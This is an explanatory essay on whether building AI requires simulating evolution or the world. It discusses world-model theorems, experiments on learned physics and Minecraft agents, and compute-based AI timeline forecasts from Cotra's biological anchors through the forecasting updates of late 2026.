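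Hutter worried that a short algorithm might have to repeat work whose results evolution had stored in human genes. Text is another, much larger source of such results. Meta, for example, trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. At four characters per token, that is roughly 60 terabytes, or 80,000 times as much data as the human genome holds.

But if the results are already in libraries and on websites, someone building an AI system needs those results and doesn't need to simulate anything. The reply therefore supports only the weaker claim that the physical world was needed once, to produce the people who wrote that material.

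Every human invention, including the pocket calculator, exists only because evolution produced people, but nobody concludes from this that arithmetic requires evolution. A defender of the argument can fairly answer that a language model depends on human examples far more directly than a calculator does, because engineers understood addition and wrote down rules for it, while nobody knows the rules for holding a conversation.

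Training a system without human examples is one way to test how much of its ability depends on them. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and beat the strongest existing programs. It did not need human examples to learn these games, although people did supply the rules. Nobody has done anything similar for intelligence in general.

Systems that inherit their knowledge from human text may also be limited by it, because text mostly records what people already know. *Echo* notes that the finite supply of good human data is a growing problem for developers who want superhuman agents. Reinforcement learning avoids this limit where a program can verify a correct answer that no human has written.

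### What a capable agent must contain

Even if training an AI doesn't require simulating the world, the AI might have to do so in order to act. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks denied this, proposing that the world is its own best model. A robot that keeps looking around and reacting to what it sees would not need an internal model of its surroundings.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent cannot be good at a wide range of long-term goals without having learned such a model. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

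- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- Each action in each state leads to a given next state with a fixed probability P, and the agent has at least two actions.
- The agent can eventually get from any state to any other.
- A goal is a chain of up to n steps, such as "charge the battery, then reach the kitchen, then open the door", or a choice between several such chains.
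- For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.5, it does at least half as well as a perfect agent would.

Someone who knows only what the agent would do when given various goals can then work out an estimate P̂ for every one of these probabilities, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a sticky door opens on 70 per cent of tries, and an agent does at least half as well as the best possible agent on chains of up to 101 steps. The error is then at most 0.09, and it shrinks as the chains get longer or the agent gets better.

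The proof works by offering the agent a choice. For example, an observer who doesn't know how often the sticky door opens could give a robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. The robot can press a blue button and then have the door open at most r times in ten tries, or it can press a red button and then have the door open more than r times in ten tries. The first button it presses shows which outcome it is aiming for.

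If r is 0, red is the better bet, and if r is 10, blue is certain to succeed, so the robot must switch somewhere in between. If the door opens 70 per cent of the time, the chance of more than six openings is 65 per cent, so a perfect robot presses red when r is 6. The chance of at most seven openings is 62 per cent, so it presses blue when r is 7. The observer can infer from this switch that the door opens between about 64 and 73 per cent of the time, without touching the door. More tries would narrow the range. An imperfect robot might switch slightly early or late, which would make the estimate less precise.

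An agent that aims only for the best immediate outcome does not need to know exact probabilities. To choose the more reliable of two doors, it has to know which one opens more often, but not how often either opens. Richens and colleagues prove that the probabilities cannot be determined from such an agent's choices. Brooks could therefore still be right that robots that only react need no model of the world.

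The assumptions are strong, and later papers have relaxed some of them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to agents that cannot see the whole state of their environment.

Lu and colleagues challenge the last assumption, that the agent does reasonably well at every goal. They prove that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its goal and present state will fall below any fixed standard on some long enough goal, because small faults compound. For example, an agent that is 1 per cent worse than the best at a certain step has 37 per cent of the best possible chance of achieving a goal that requires that step 100 times, and 0.004 per cent if the goal requires it 1,000 times.

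Their own theorem covers one transition at a time. If an agent does well at goals that depend on a particular transition, its choices must encode an accurate estimate of that transition. Its model of other transitions may be completely wrong. Richens and colleagues had seen something similar in an experiment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the assumption, but the models recovered from their choices were still accurate on average.

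Something like a necessity claim is therefore true, but it is much weaker than the claim about simulating the Earth. The theorem concerns states such as "door open" and "battery charged", and an agent can have accurate expectations about those without representing molecules. The theorem also shows only that the agent's choices contain the information needed for a simulation, not that the agent ever runs one. It is therefore compatible with the algorithm view.

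### Planets without gravity

A model that predicts what will happen may contain no account of why. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a network with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. The network learned to predict each planet's next position, much as a language model predicts the next token. Its predictions one step ahead were extremely accurate, with an average squared error about 6,000 times smaller than if it had assumed that each planet stays where it is.

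They then checked whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G m₁m₂ ÷ r²

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They trained the network a little further on a sample of true forces and had it predict the rest. A network that had worked out the masses and distances should have needed only a few examples. This one did badly. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described its answers, they found a different one for each of five groups of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One of them was

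F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

A simple program that received the true masses and positions led them to Newton's law every time.

Networks that had learned the board game Othello behaved similarly. They almost always proposed legal moves, but when the researchers trained one to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places. The incorrect board still allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had tracked about as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move.

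Vafa and colleagues also gave a small test to three leading language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other forces. Most of the results were poor, although the models' training text must have included Newton's law many times. But the prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces, and newer models have since replaced all three.

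Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced the orbit network's failure to the way it received its data in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The network initially represented each token with unrelated random numbers, so it had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. Without an accurate measure of distance, it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

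Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Their network then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. To get from Kepler to Newton, they let the network see only the most recent positions. Newton's laws need no more than that, because over a short time Δt

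next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. A network that could see a long stretch of the orbit continued the curve. One that could see only the last few points represented the force.

This result is encouraging for the hope that learning systems will find the laws behind their data, but the researchers could limit the network to recent positions because they already knew that Newton's laws have that form. Someone studying a system with unknown laws would have to guess which restriction to try.

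Vafa's results are consistent with the theorem about agents. Richens and colleagues count any accurate table of what follows what as a world model, and by that standard the orbit network had a very good one. Vafa and colleagues require a world model to carry over to new tasks. Their experiments provide evidence both for and against the necessity claim. The network predicted orbits very accurately without working out the physics behind them, so that task did not require the physics. But the network was of little use for a closely related task, which is a bad sign in a system that is supposed to be general.

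### Learning by trying things

The orbit network learned from records and could not experiment on the planets. Language models have the same limitation during pre-training, and several prominent researchers think it is the main problem with current AI.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton published "Welcome to the Era of Experience" in 2025. Amii, the Canadian institute that hosted Sutton's talk on the paper, describes the proposal as a shift from learning only from human data to learning from an AI's own interactions and observations (*The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*, 2025). Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, links it to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 proofs based on human work, then generated some 100 million more by practising with software that checks proofs.

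VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* calls the paper it discusses conceptual and forward-looking, which seems fair. Most situations in life lack the instant, reliable feedback that a proof checker gives. Raw experience is also poor training data. *Echo* describes agents' work logs as noisy and full of trial and error, and its method relies on users to refine them.

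Silver and Sutton's proposal doesn't require a simulated Earth, because an agent can get its experience from the real one. But like the robots that Shulman and Bostrom considered, the agent would then have to learn in real time, and its mistakes could be expensive.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" (2022) that AI needs a world model that it learns mostly by watching. He has also said repeatedly that language models will not reach human-level intelligence by predicting text. In talks he has supported this by comparing the data a child takes in with the data used to train a language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain roughly two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes. A large language model is trained on about the same amount of text, which would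 take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

The comparison shows how little of the world reaches a language model directly. But people blind from birth take in far fewer bytes than sighted people and are no less intelligent, so the number of bytes can't be what matters most.

LeCun's world model is meant to predict an abstract summary of a scene rather than simulate its physics in the ordinary sense. It would ignore details that are both unpredictable and irrelevant. For example, a camera pointed at a tree records thousands of fluttering leaves, and LeCun thinks trying to predict each one is wasted effort.

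Other researchers do predict every frame. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people now use "world model" for many kinds of systems, including video generators and learned simulators. A learned simulator is a network trained on observations of a world to generate more of it and respond to actions. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, produces a scene from a written description and lets a user move around in it at 24 frames a second. The scene stays consistent for a few minutes, although Genie 3's developers did not program it with the laws of motion.

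An agent can practise inside such a simulator. The Dreamer series of programs does this in *Minecraft*, where finding a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and a long chain of preparations. Dreamer learns a world model of the game, then trains mostly on futures the model predicts. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the third version was the first program to collect diamonds from scratch without human examples or lessons of increasing difficulty. Every copy the researchers trained collected diamonds within 100 million steps of play, or about 58 days at the game's normal speed.

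*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in *Minecraft* without playing the game during training. It learned a world model from recordings of the game and practised inside that model. When it then played the real game, it obtained a diamond in a small minority of attempts. It did much better than an earlier OpenAI agent that had learned from a hundred times as much data, and practising inside the world model worked better than only imitating the recordings.

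Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of people playing, much as a language model learns from human writing. The earlier version needed no human players, but it did need access to the game itself. In both cases, the agent practised in a simulation that a learning algorithm had built, and the simulation took a tiny fraction of the computation anyone has proposed for rerunning evolution.

### When the world contains people

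The journalist Timothy Lee doubts that the approach used in *Minecraft*, a world made mostly of blocks, will work in a world full of people. In *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, an essay in his newsletter Understanding AI, he answers a reader who had argued that the real world follows simple rules, like chess. The reader suggested that a computer could therefore simulate physics and train a network on the results.

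Lee agrees that this works for some mechanical tasks. A robot hand that OpenAI trained in simulation could manipulate a real Rubik's Cube. Driving is harder. By 2021 the self-driving car company Waymo had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, yet its cars still had trouble following directions from police officers. Lee argues that accurately simulating an officer directing traffic would require simulating his brain as well as his body, and that no computer can do that.

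He also thinks that simulation cannot replace information about the real world. An AI that planned an invasion by simulating it thousands of times would still need to know where the other side's troops were and how good their morale was, and it could not deduce this from physics. Similarly, nobody can simulate every atom of a rocket, so the programmer has to decide what to leave out, and doing this safely requires knowing how rockets fail. An engineer who overlooks a possible failure in the design is likely to overlook it in the simulator too.

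Lee is surely right that a good simulator needs real data. Waymo could make its simulator realistic because it had millions of miles of recorded driving to check it against. If this holds in general, people have to learn a lot about the world before they can simulate it well, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to get intelligence by simulating the world first and understanding it later.

Lee's point about brains is weaker. Human drivers understand a police officer's gestures without simulating any neurons, and a language model can predict what people will write without a model of anyone's brain. A coarse model of behaviour, learned from many examples, may be good enough for many purposes. Waymo's record gives this some support. Its driverless service did not use freeways when Lee wrote but has since begun to, though nobody has simulated a driver's brain.

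But there are hardly any recordings of the situations that worry Lee most, such as invasions, whereas recordings of pedestrians crossing a road are plentiful. Learned simulators also have trouble with such situations, and Google DeepMind says that Genie 3 does not yet accurately model interactions between several independent agents.

Developers could fill a simulated world with copies of the AI, much as AlphaGo trained by playing against itself. This works well in Go because the rules are the same whoever is playing. Copies driving on simulated roads would learn to deal with one another, but they might still misread a human officer waving them through a red light.

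## What each view implies about when AI arrives

To estimate the date when somebody could afford to rerun evolution, a forecaster needs to know how much computing that would take and how fast computing grows. That date is the earliest AI could arrive if AI requires rerunning evolution, but the latest if rerunning evolution is only one way to get it.

The latest date holds only if the estimate covers everything, including the simulated world and any repeat runs needed because of bad luck. Somebody also has to write the simulation and wait for it to finish. A simulation that becomes affordable in 2100 but takes sixty years to run won't finish before 2160.

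On the algorithm view, computing power alone doesn't determine the earliest or latest date AI could arrive. The missing algorithm might run on existing hardware and still take a century to find, or someone might find it next year.

### Years per order of magnitude

Computing grows by multiplication, so it is easiest to count in orders of magnitude:

years = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

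The largest known training run, for Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's evolution anchor is 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is 14.3 orders of magnitude more. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, it will reach the anchor in about 20 years. If it only doubles every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, it will grow by 0.15 orders of magnitude a year and take about 95 years.

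| What has to be simulated | FLOP | Years at fivefold growth a year | Years at a doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One brain for thirty years, as spiking neurons | 10²⁷ | less than 1 | 2 |
| One brain for thirty years, with its small molecules | 10³⁴ | 10 | 49 |
| All nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 20 | 95 |
| The same, with Erdil's allowance for luck | 10⁴⁷ | 29 | 135 |
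| Living things and their surroundings, atom by atom | 10⁶⁰ | 48 | about 220 |

Each extra order of magnitude adds 1.4 years at the faster rate and 6.6 at the slower one. Disagreement about how coarse a simulated world could be therefore matters much less if fivefold growth continues.

Nobody can scan a human brain in the detail that emulation requires. That is what holds emulation back, rather than computing, and the formula leaves it out, so the brain rows look more encouraging than they should.

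### Why fivefold growth cannot last

A training run can grow because a company spends more on it, each dollar buys more computing, or the run lasts longer. Most of the recent growth can't have come from cheaper computing. Suppose that Grok 4's training cost $500 million and that the price of computing halves every two years. To keep training runs growing fivefold a year, spending on a single run would have to grow about three and a half times a year. It would pass a trillion dollars in about six years, and the yearly output of the world economy, roughly $100 trillion, in about ten.

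If spending stopped growing at a trillion dollars, any further growth in computation would have to come from cheaper computing. Reaching 10⁴¹ FLOP would then take about 73 years instead of 20, and reaching 10⁶⁰ about 200 instead of 48.

Energy is a harder limit. Current AI chips do roughly 10¹² FLOP per joule, so at today's efficiency the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP would use as much energy as all the sunlight the Earth absorbs in 25,000 years. Landauer's limit restricts how much chips can improve. If one FLOP takes at least 100 bit erasures, it uses at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules at everyday temperatures. At that minimum, the evolution anchor would use about as much energy as the world used in 55 years at the 2010 rate, which is conceivable for a very rich civilisation. The atom-by-atom simulation would need all the energy the Sun emits in about 25 million years. Computers that avoid erasing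 information might avoid this limit, but nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

So the figure of 48 years for 10⁶⁰ FLOP is arithmetic, not a forecast. If AI requires a simulation of that kind, people will probably never build AI.

Growth in the computing used to train AI may already have slowed a little. In February 2026, Scott Alexander reviewed how Cotra's forecast had fared on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. His *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses figures from Epoch AI that put this growth at 3.6 times a year, including companies' plans for the next few years. At that rate the evolution anchor is 26 years away. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply, points out that GPT-5 probably took at most about ten times as much computing to train as GPT-4, whereas earlier numbered models took about a hundred times as much as the one before.

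Alexander also gives a much faster growth rate, 10.7 times a year, for what he calls effective compute. This multiplies the growth in computing by 3.0 because better algorithms let developers train an equally good model with less computing. At that rate, the evolution anchor would fall to 14 years. But this assumes that better algorithms for training language models also reduce the computing needed to simulate worms, and someone who thinks the simulation is necessary has no reason to accept that.

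### The evolution anchor as a latest date

In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom estimated how long it would take for computers to become powerful enough to replay evolution in a year. They put the requirement at between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The fastest supercomputer then, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which left a gap of 15 to 28 orders of magnitude. Ordinary computers had recently been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, and at that rate the gap would take between 100 and 188 years to close. They concluded that even a century of Moore's law would not be enough, and that more hardware, specialised hardware or longer runs would add only a few orders of magnitude.

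That has held up fairly well. Spread over a year, Grok 4's training comes to 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 1,600 times the K computer's speed. The old trend would have given a factor of about 90 over the same thirteen years, so an enormous rise in spending added only a little over one order of magnitude to the trend. Even that overstates the gain, because AI chips do less precise arithmetic.

The larger uncertainty is how much of evolution's wasted computation an engineer could avoid. Shulman and Bostrom guess a saving of 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, which would bring the date forward by 34, 67 or 168 years at their rate of progress. With the largest saving and the simplest neuron model, enough computing power was already available when they wrote. With the smallest saving and the most detailed model, it arrives around 2166, so the range is too wide to be much use for setting a latest date.

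Cotra made the evolution anchor one part of a larger calculation. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), she began by estimating how much computing the brain does, then worked out how much computing it would take to train a neural network that does as much, and adjusted for better algorithms. She put 65 per cent of the weight on three versions of this brain-sized network, which differed in the length of the tasks they had to learn from, and 10 per cent on the evolution anchor.

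Because it had so little weight, it hardly moved the middle of her forecast, though it did extend the late end. Alexander reports that the model's forecast barely changes if only the most plausible anchor is kept, which is a network as large as a brain that learns tasks lasting hours to days.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy when Cotra wrote the report, defended the anchor as an upper bound. He noted that even someone who relied on it alone would get about a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI this century from Cotra's model. That is much sooner than Shulman and Bostrom's century of Moore's law would suggest, mainly because Cotra counted rising budgets and better algorithms as well as better chips.

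Sempere's objection about the computation needed to simulate the environment is most serious when the anchor is used as an upper bound, because an upper bound has to include everything. Giving every worm its own graphics card brings the total to 10⁴⁸ FLOP, which makes the latest date 10 years later if computation grows fivefold a year and 46 years later if it doubles every two years. For someone who thinks the simulation is necessary, the same correction makes the *earliest* date later, so they should welcome the objection.

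### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, attacked the whole method in 2021. He argued mainly that evolution and engineers use computing so differently that the amount one needs can't be used to estimate the amount the other needs. Similarly, a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive as soon as computers can draw 20 watts.

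An engineer can work out why a design works and apply the reason elsewhere, which evolution cannot do. Yudkowsky expected people to build AI through such insights, using much less computing than evolution did. He also thought people had been making the same mistake for decades. In the 1980s, for example, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power and predicted human-level machines by about 2010.

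Karnofsky replied that even though evolution and engineering are different processes, it is reasonable to guess that engineers will need no more computing than evolution used. He granted that the comparison was loose and that a reader had to share some of Cotra's intuitions to find it persuasive.

I think they were mostly addressing different claims. Yudkowsky objects that engineers may need far less computation than evolution did, which is compatible with using evolution as an upper bound. One participant in the discussion guessed that he would accept the computation needed for a sufficiently detailed simulation of evolution as an upper bound, but would call it too large and too uncertain to help predict when AI will arrive. The estimates above make that criticism hard to deny. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger against giving the anchor a tenth of the weight in an estimate of what AI will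 actually require.

A different reply was that engineering and evolution aren't entirely separate processes. Engineers can study what evolution made, and the design of neural networks draws partly on the brain. If engineers copied the brain completely, they would reach the same result as evolution, even by a different route. But this argument supports a comparison with the brain's own computing, and gives no reason to count the computing of every animal that ever lived.

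Carl Shulman defended the emphasis on computing more generally. The computing power available to AI researchers had grown by many orders of magnitude, and the number of researchers by only a few, so computing power was more likely to have driven progress. More computing power also helps people find better algorithms, because they can run more experiments. But many newer algorithms beat older ones even on old hardware. Researchers decades ago would have used them if they had thought of them, which suggests that progress was also limited by how quickly people came up with ideas.

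Yudkowsky assumes that engineers can take their own route to AI. People who accept the necessity claim reject that assumption, so they can't use his objection.

### The input that failed

Cotra's central date in the 2050s now looks much too late. In a review, Alexander attributes the error to her forecast of algorithmic progress rather than to her biological anchors. Her estimates of how much companies would spend and how much computing that would buy were close. But she expected algorithms to improve by about 30 per cent a year, and on Epoch AI's figures they improved by about 200 per cent.

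Cotra's main source was a study of image-recognition programs by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing needed to match a program called AlexNet fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months, which is an improvement of 68 per cent a year. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers could aim directly at a narrow test of image recognition but not yet at transformative AI. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already found most of the savings, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

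She had been open about the weakness, writing that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

The error compounds each year. Alexander says that the forecast required effective compute to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude. If it grew 3.6 times a year, as Cotra and her successor Tom Davidson expected, that would take 22 years. At 10.7 times a year, it would take 12. Davidson's version of the model, which also allowed for AI speeding up AI research, had given a median date of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into it, the date became 2030.

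The calculation depended little on the evolution anchor. Alexander quotes the anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, although Cotra's own multiplication gives 10⁴¹, and his verdict on her forecast would be the same with either figure. The difference matters to someone using the anchor to estimate a date, because four orders of magnitude take about 6 years to cover if compute grows fivefold a year and about 27 if it doubles every two years.

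Alexander also revisits a criticism by the blogger Nostalgebraist, who thought the model mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing gets cheaper forever, any computation will eventually be affordable, even a simulation of 500 million years of evolution. Alexander answers that AI seems likely to arrive before Moore's law ends. This is a fair defence of Cotra's forecast, but not of the argument from simulated evolution, which needs computing to keep getting cheaper for at least several more decades.

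*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the review is too kind. It compares Cotra's method to a Fermi estimate, which multiplies several rough guesses in the hope that their errors partly cancel. If five guesses are each off by about a factor of two, the product will typically be off by less than a factor of five. But this works only when every guess has some connection to the truth. The essay argues that the worms prove Cotra's guesses did not meet this condition, because what individual nematodes compute has no bearing on how humans evolved.

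That goes slightly too far, because nematodes are animals with nervous systems and an upper bound can include things that turn out to be irrelevant. But the essay is right about the general danger. Guesses at the computation needed to simulate a world range from a negligible fraction of what the brains need to many times as much. Nobody knows the right figure, and averaging the guesses won't provide it.

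The two essays also disagree about whether the new approach Yudkowsky predicted has arrived. Since 2024, developers have improved language models by letting them reason at length before they answer, which uses more computing for each question. One essay counts this as the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind, but Alexander thinks it was too small to overturn a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude. One commenter says the extra reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits how much of it developers can use. Alexander credits Yudkowsky with a simpler argument that AI would come before the 2050s, because either the existing approach would work sooner than Cotra thought or somebody would find a better one.

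### When the date depends on a discovery

On the algorithm view, when AI arrives depends on the chance of finding the procedure in a given year. If that chance is a steady 2 per cent, researchers have even odds of success within 34 years, and if it is 10 per cent, within seven. Forecasters can't work out which figure to use from the growth of computing.

Carlsmith's estimate for thirty years of a brain's work is 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs passed that figure around 2021, counting back from Grok 4 at fivefold growth a year. An algorithm as efficient as the brain's could therefore run on existing machines, which suggests that computing power is no longer the obvious obstacle.

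Whether the chance of AI arriving in a given year is rising depends on what AI still lacks. More computing raises that chance if Kokotajlo or Sutton is right, but barely changes it if Deutsch is right. The chance might also rise because AI systems now do some of the research.

This last possibility dominates the forecasts of late 2026. On 5 November, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a report after four of its researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. They estimated that AI there was improving about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the increase came from AI's own help.

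Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded five days later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI that a company would rather have than the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028. This second milestone is closer to this report's definition of human-level AI.

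Most of their methods extend a recent trend. One projects AI's research taste, its judgement of which experiments are worth running, and gives a date in the second half of 2027. Another projects the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated and gives late 2027. A third projects how much more productive researchers say AI makes them and gives mid-2028.

These forecasts change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The forecasts hardly changed in August. In November, Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher fell from about 2030 to 2027, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Mowshowitz, a blogger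 who follows AI closely, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that people are overreacting.

The evidence behind the latest change is hard for outsiders to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted the most important data in METR's report, saying the data would help competitors. OpenAI then published richer data about its own research and found only a small speed-up on a similar measure.

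Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the fast forecasts rely too much on tests that a program can mark automatically, when real work is messier. He uses OpenAI's records of the length of real research tasks that its models can complete with an 80 per cent chance of success. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than the fast forecasts implied. This evidence covers a short period at one company, but it comes from the kind of work the forecasts are about.

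Alexander's forecast falls in between. In *My AI Opinions*, he puts the chance that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs at 25 per cent by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. One reason he gives for possible delay is a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028, which could also slow the discovery of better algorithms if that discovery depends on computing power.

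None of these forecasts rests on simulating evolution. The nearest connection is that the AI Futures Project kept Cotra's idea of counting effective compute towards a target. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that the group's original model bases its target on METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, not on animals or brains. Cotra herself now works at METR. Mother Jones quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", and she also said that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

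The date when human-level AI arrives would also help test the necessity claim. Even if the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run in 2030 would use about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, nearly eleven orders of magnitude less than Cotra's estimate for evolution. If human-level AI arrived by then, nobody could have produced it by rerunning evolution at anything near the scale Cotra estimated. If it hadn't arrived by 2045, that would weakly support the necessity claim, since a missing algorithm would explain the delay equally well.
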